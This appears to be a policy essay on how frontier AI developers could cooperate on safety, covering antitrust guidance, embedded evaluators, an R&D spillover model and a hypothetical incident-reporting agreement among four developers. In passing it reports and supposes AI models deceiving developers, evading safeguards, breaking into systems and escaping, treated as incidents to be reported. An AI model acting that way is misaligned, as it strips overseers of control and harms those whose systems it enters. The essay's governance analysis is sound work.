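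Frontier AI has few companies, which should make an agreement easier to reach, but the companies in that group keep changing. Inflection AI was one of the first seven to make promises to the White House in July 2023, and by the following March Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff. xAI, which Elon Musk also announced in July 2023, was not one of the seven. INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety organization, always knows who its members should be because a utility can't open a reactor without a licence. But anyone with enough money and chips can train a frontier model, and no existing agreement obliges a newcomer to join.

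## What would make cooperation more likely

Both newcomers and companies already at the frontier would have reason to join a safety agreement if membership brought them something they wanted, or if staying out put them at a disadvantage. Five changes could make joining more attractive.

| Condition | Obstacle it removes | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow legal clarity | Fear of antitrust suits | Congress, the DOJ and the FTC |
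| A trusted intermediary | Fear of showing secrets to a rival | An industry body, an outside evaluator or a government agency |
| Verification | Fear that others will cheat | Embedded evaluators and auditors |
| A cost that falls on every leading company at once | The hope of gaining from a rival's trouble | Usually an accident or a common enemy, but a law could do it |
| Rewards for members | Free-riding | Governments, insurers and large customers |

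Legal clarity is probably the easiest condition to meet, because officials can issue guidance without waiting for Congress. Guidance binds only the agency that issues it, but according to Mondaq's briefing, courts may find it persuasive when states or customers sue.

Restoring the guidelines that the DOJ and FTC withdrew in 2024 would not be enough. Felstead explains that their safety zones covered partners with a combined market share of up to 20%, or joint research that faced at least three independent competing efforts. Four leading AI developers would probably exceed 20%, and there might not be three comparable efforts outside the group. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, reports a proposal from the research group ICLE to set the limit for joint research at 25%, which would help only slightly more. Guidance would be more useful if it named activities companies may do together,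 such as exchanging incident reports. Even then, it would help only companies that wanted to cooperate, and the 2025 cross-tests went ahead without such guidance.

An intermediary can receive information that rivals should not see and pass on only the parts they need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for what its members share, all for safety and security. For example, a company may use a rival's report to improve its defences but not its products. However, the Forum has no obvious way to check how members use the reports.

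An evaluator working inside several companies could spot the same flaw in two models without showing either company the other's work. Holland & Knight notes that embedding evaluators does not require competitors to coordinate, so it should carry little antitrust risk.

These evaluators could also verify that companies keep their promises. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and that Goodfire will analyse models during training. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom US regulators station inside large banks. Unlike a bank, though, an AI company can restrict its evaluators' access or let their contracts expire.

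AI companies' work against distillation is the best evidence that a shared cost brings rivals together. US officials have estimated that unauthorised copying costs American labs billions of dollars in profit a year, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed it was sharing information about copying through the Forum. Google and Anthropic declined to comment.

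Accidents usually cost one company much more than the others. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. OpenAI's rivals don't have to pay for that lawsuit and might gain customers from it. Congress could spread the cost by making every frontier developer help compensate the victims of a major accident, as the owners of nuclear reactors must. Careful companies would then have a financial reason to demand better safety from careless ones.

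Rewards have already encouraged some cooperation. Anthropic set up a consortium called Project Glasswing to scan critical infrastructure for security flaws, and gave members exclusive access to a powerful model, Mythos Preview. This access is a good reason to join, but *The “Safety” Cartel* cites ProMarket's analysis that the arrangement could break antitrust law. Governments can also press companies to cooperate. OpenAI wrote that its agreements with evaluators support its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord. No insurer or large customer appears to require AI companies to join a safety body.

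Shared losses and gains probably matter most, because they can make a company want to cooperate. The other three conditions mainly help companies that already want to.

### The economics of joint research

Companies that agree to work together still have to decide how much to spend. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published the standard model of this problem in 1988, in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product. If one does x units of research, its cost per unit of output falls by x and its rival's falls by βx, where the spillover β ranges from 0 (the rival gets no benefit) to 1 (the rival benefits just as much). Research costs γx²/2, so each extra unit is more expensive than the last. After doing their research, the firms choose how much to produce.

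Some of a rival's research leaks and lowers a firm's own costs, but the research also makes the rival a stronger competitor. In this model, the net effect on the firm's sales is proportional to 2β − 1, where β is the share of the benefit that leaks, so the firm gains if β is above one-half and loses if it is below. A firm deciding alone ignores its effect on the other firm, so when β is above one-half, it does less research than the two would choose together.

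Suppose the market price is a − bQ, where Q is the firms' total output, and each firm's cost per unit before any research is c. A firm acting alone does this much research:

x = (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If the firms choose their research together to maximise their combined profits, but still compete on sales, each does this much:

x = (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The table gives the results when a − c is 100, b is 1 and γ is 2.

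| Spillover (β) | Research per firm, deciding alone | Research per firm, deciding together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 12.5 |
| 0.25 | 25.7 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.75 | 18.3 | 29.5 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 40.0 |

When little of each firm's research leaks to the other, the two firms agree to do less of it, because much of that research only takes customers from the other firm. The US government accused carmakers of a similar agreement over exhaust controls. When most of the research leaks, a joint project raises investment considerably.

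An agreement to share findings can backfire if each firm still sets its own research budget. Suppose β, the share of each firm's research that reaches its rival, is 0.25, and the firms then agree to share everything, which raises it to 1. Research per firm falls from 25.7 to 14.3. The reduction in each firm's costs, including the part that comes from its rival's research, shrinks from 32.1 to 28.6. If the firms also set their budgets together, each firm's costs fall by 80.

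Consortia can also reduce research spending. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that Sematech, the American chip consortium, had led its members to spend about $300 million a year less on research. This may have been an improvement if the members had been duplicating each other's work. In AI safety, some duplication is useful, as the 2025 cross-tests showed.

The model fits AI safety badly. In the model, firms collect the benefits of research as profit, but much of the benefit of preventing an AI disaster would go to the public, so even a joint project that was ideal for its members would spend too little. The model also treats a firm as worse off, leaks aside, when its rival improves. But if a rival's accident would hurt the whole industry, a firm gains from making that rival safer, so joint research can be worthwhile even when less than half of it leaks.

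AI companies can also influence β by publishing a method or keeping it secret, and β differs between a jailbreak report and a training method. In the model, both firms carry out the joint plan, but a real company could call capabilities research "safety" to meet its quota. Developers outside the project could also use whatever the project published without paying.

### An incident agreement between four developers

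Incident reports are a good place to start, because they can help rivals without giving away much of a product. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues add in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that some risks may become apparent only after release.

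*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices in designing an incident reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, whether harm must have happened, how to enforce reporting, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. The hypothetical agreement below makes those choices for four rival developers, A, B, C and D, whose goal is to stop one company's failure from happening at another.

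| Question | Rule | Obstacle it meets |
|---|---|---|
| What must members report? | A model enters a system without permission. A model deceives its developer or evades a safeguard, except in a test designed to provoke this. Someone steals or tampers with a model. A safeguard against weapons misuse fails in a way that could affect other models. Near misses of all four count | Disagreement about what an incident is |
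| By when? | Within 24 hours of discovery if others are in danger, otherwise within seven days. A report on the causes follows within 60 days | Delay while rivals remain exposed |
| To whom? | An independent intermediary that all four fund equally. Employees can also report to it directly | Reluctance to confess to a competitor |
| How does the intermediary conceal the source? | It removes names, exact dates and model details, and sorts reports into broad categories | Embarrassment and loss of secrets |
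| Who may read the reports? | The intermediary's staff read them in full. Named safety and security staff at each member read edited versions, which they may use only for safety | Use of reports to improve products |
| What must recipients do? | Tell the intermediary within seven days whether the same flaw affects them | Warnings that nobody acts on |
| What may members never discuss? | Release dates, prices, customers, training plans or a joint response | Antitrust risk |
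| What happens to a member that hides an incident? | The intermediary names it publicly. It forfeits a deposit and receives only urgent warnings for a year | Cheating and free-riding |

The agreement covers more incidents than the law does. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents that have caused harm, not near misses. California's law mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would probably count in California only if it met that description, whereas the agreement would cover it as unauthorised access.

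The Forum argues that reporting near misses should be voluntary, because broad reporting duties can make serious warnings harder to spot and discourage companies from mentioning early signs of trouble. Sidhu and colleagues cite a proposal from Georgetown University researchers to require companies to report every incident and near miss. The agreement requires reports of near misses, but only for the four listed events.

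Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Here, members would file one report per cause, stating how often the failure occurred and how many runs they checked, so that the intermediary could compare rates instead of raw counts.

The deadlines are close to existing ones. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days otherwise, while the EU allows between two and 15 days. The Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies must already know the cause. The European Commission's form avoids this by having companies give the likely cause first and the definite one in a final report.

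Employees need their own channel for reporting incidents because automated monitors miss many of them. Yan and colleagues (2025), whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. A direct channel also makes it harder for managers to hide what their staff have seen.

SAFA, the planned standards body, could act as the intermediary. But if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic joined the agreement, they would be reporting to an organisation they had founded. An independent board and staff with no stake in any developer would be safer.

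*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that confidential reporting, as in aviation, could make companies worry less about their reputations. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends replacing written accounts with standard categories, each broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. A category such as "unauthorised access during testing" protects the source but doesn't explain how to prevent such access. The intermediary would therefore send technical details only in urgent warnings, and its routine summaries would mention a category only after at least two members had reported something in it.

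The ban on commercial topics follows Felstead's account of what competitors should not exchange. The intermediary's lawyers would check every outgoing report, and each recipient would decide on its own whether to change or delay a model. Mondaq's briefing likewise advises companies to limit how much sensitive information they exchange and to keep their decisions independent.

Members would face a penalty for hiding an incident, but not for the incident itself. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to EU aviation rules that require reporting and protect the person who reports. Embedded evaluators would check for concealment by comparing each company's internal logs with what it had told the intermediary.

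The size of the deposit depends on how often evaluators would find hidden incidents. If hiding an incident saves a company G and the chance of discovery is p, the penalty has to be more than G/p. For example, if G is $50 million and evaluators find a quarter of hidden incidents, the penalty must exceed $200 million. If they find half, it must exceed $100 million.

Under these rules, Google would have had at most a week to report its model's break-ins of May 2026 once it noticed them.

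### Where the agreement would still fail

Four members are too few for real anonymity. If A receives a report from another member, it must have come from B, C or D. If only one of them has a model capable of what the report describes, A can identify the source. Adding members would help, but each new member could also leak information.

Lawsuits are a more serious problem. A private contract cannot stop a court from demanding the reports, and a state suing over 80 incidents would want to see them. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to legal reporting duties. Only a statute could properly protect the reports from use in court, and it would have to leave victims another way to prove what happened.

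The deposit might also be unenforceable. US courts generally refuse to enforce a contract penalty far larger than the loss it is meant to cover, and the harm to other members from one hidden report would be hard to value. Members might then have to rely on publicizing the violation and withholding routine reports from the violator, which may not deter a company with a lot to hide.

A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed, so a member might monitor its models less so that it has less to report. Evaluators could discourage this by checking the monitoring as well as the reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could send convincing false reports to distract officials from real incidents. The intermediary could accept reports only from members and verified employees, but it would then miss warnings from customers and independent researchers.

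Under a private scheme, the public and governments would learn little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) values reporting partly because it narrows the gap between what companies and governments know. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges reporting arrangements by whether they have official channels, legal duties and published records of how officials handled specific incidents. The four companies could publish yearly totals, but they could not give themselves legal duties or make a fifth developer join.

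### Why a pause is harder

The agreement works partly by keeping rivals from discussing release dates and training plans, but a coordinated pause requires them to agree on both. Although an intermediary can hide which company had an accident, it can't hide which companies have stopped training, because each will continue to hold back only if it knows the others are doing so too.

Guidance modelled on cybersecurity would not settle whether a joint pause is legal, because a pause restricts output. Felstead suggests amending the law on joint research to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. The Banks–Schiff bill would also permit pauses. Congress would have to pass either measure, whereas the agencies could issue guidance on incident reports themselves.

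Verification also has to be much better, because a member that hides one large training run may gain a lead that the others can't close. Hiding one near miss matters less, since the others can still learn from the rest. Suppose the lead is worth $10 billion and evaluators have a 25% chance of finding the run. The penalty would have to exceed $40 billion to deter hiding it, and no company is likely to put down that much as a deposit. The rewards for staying in the agreement would have to be similarly large, and preferential access to government contracts might not be enough.

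Shared danger is the condition most likely to help, because a disaster that threatened every developer could make each of them prefer to stop. But the companies would need to have worked out the terms in advance. The incident agreement could give them a warning, which would be better than waiting for a disaster. If the intermediary learned that models at three companies had escaped in the same way, it could warn all four members within a day. Each would then know that the whole industry faced the danger, but would still have to decide whether to stop without knowing what its rivals would do.
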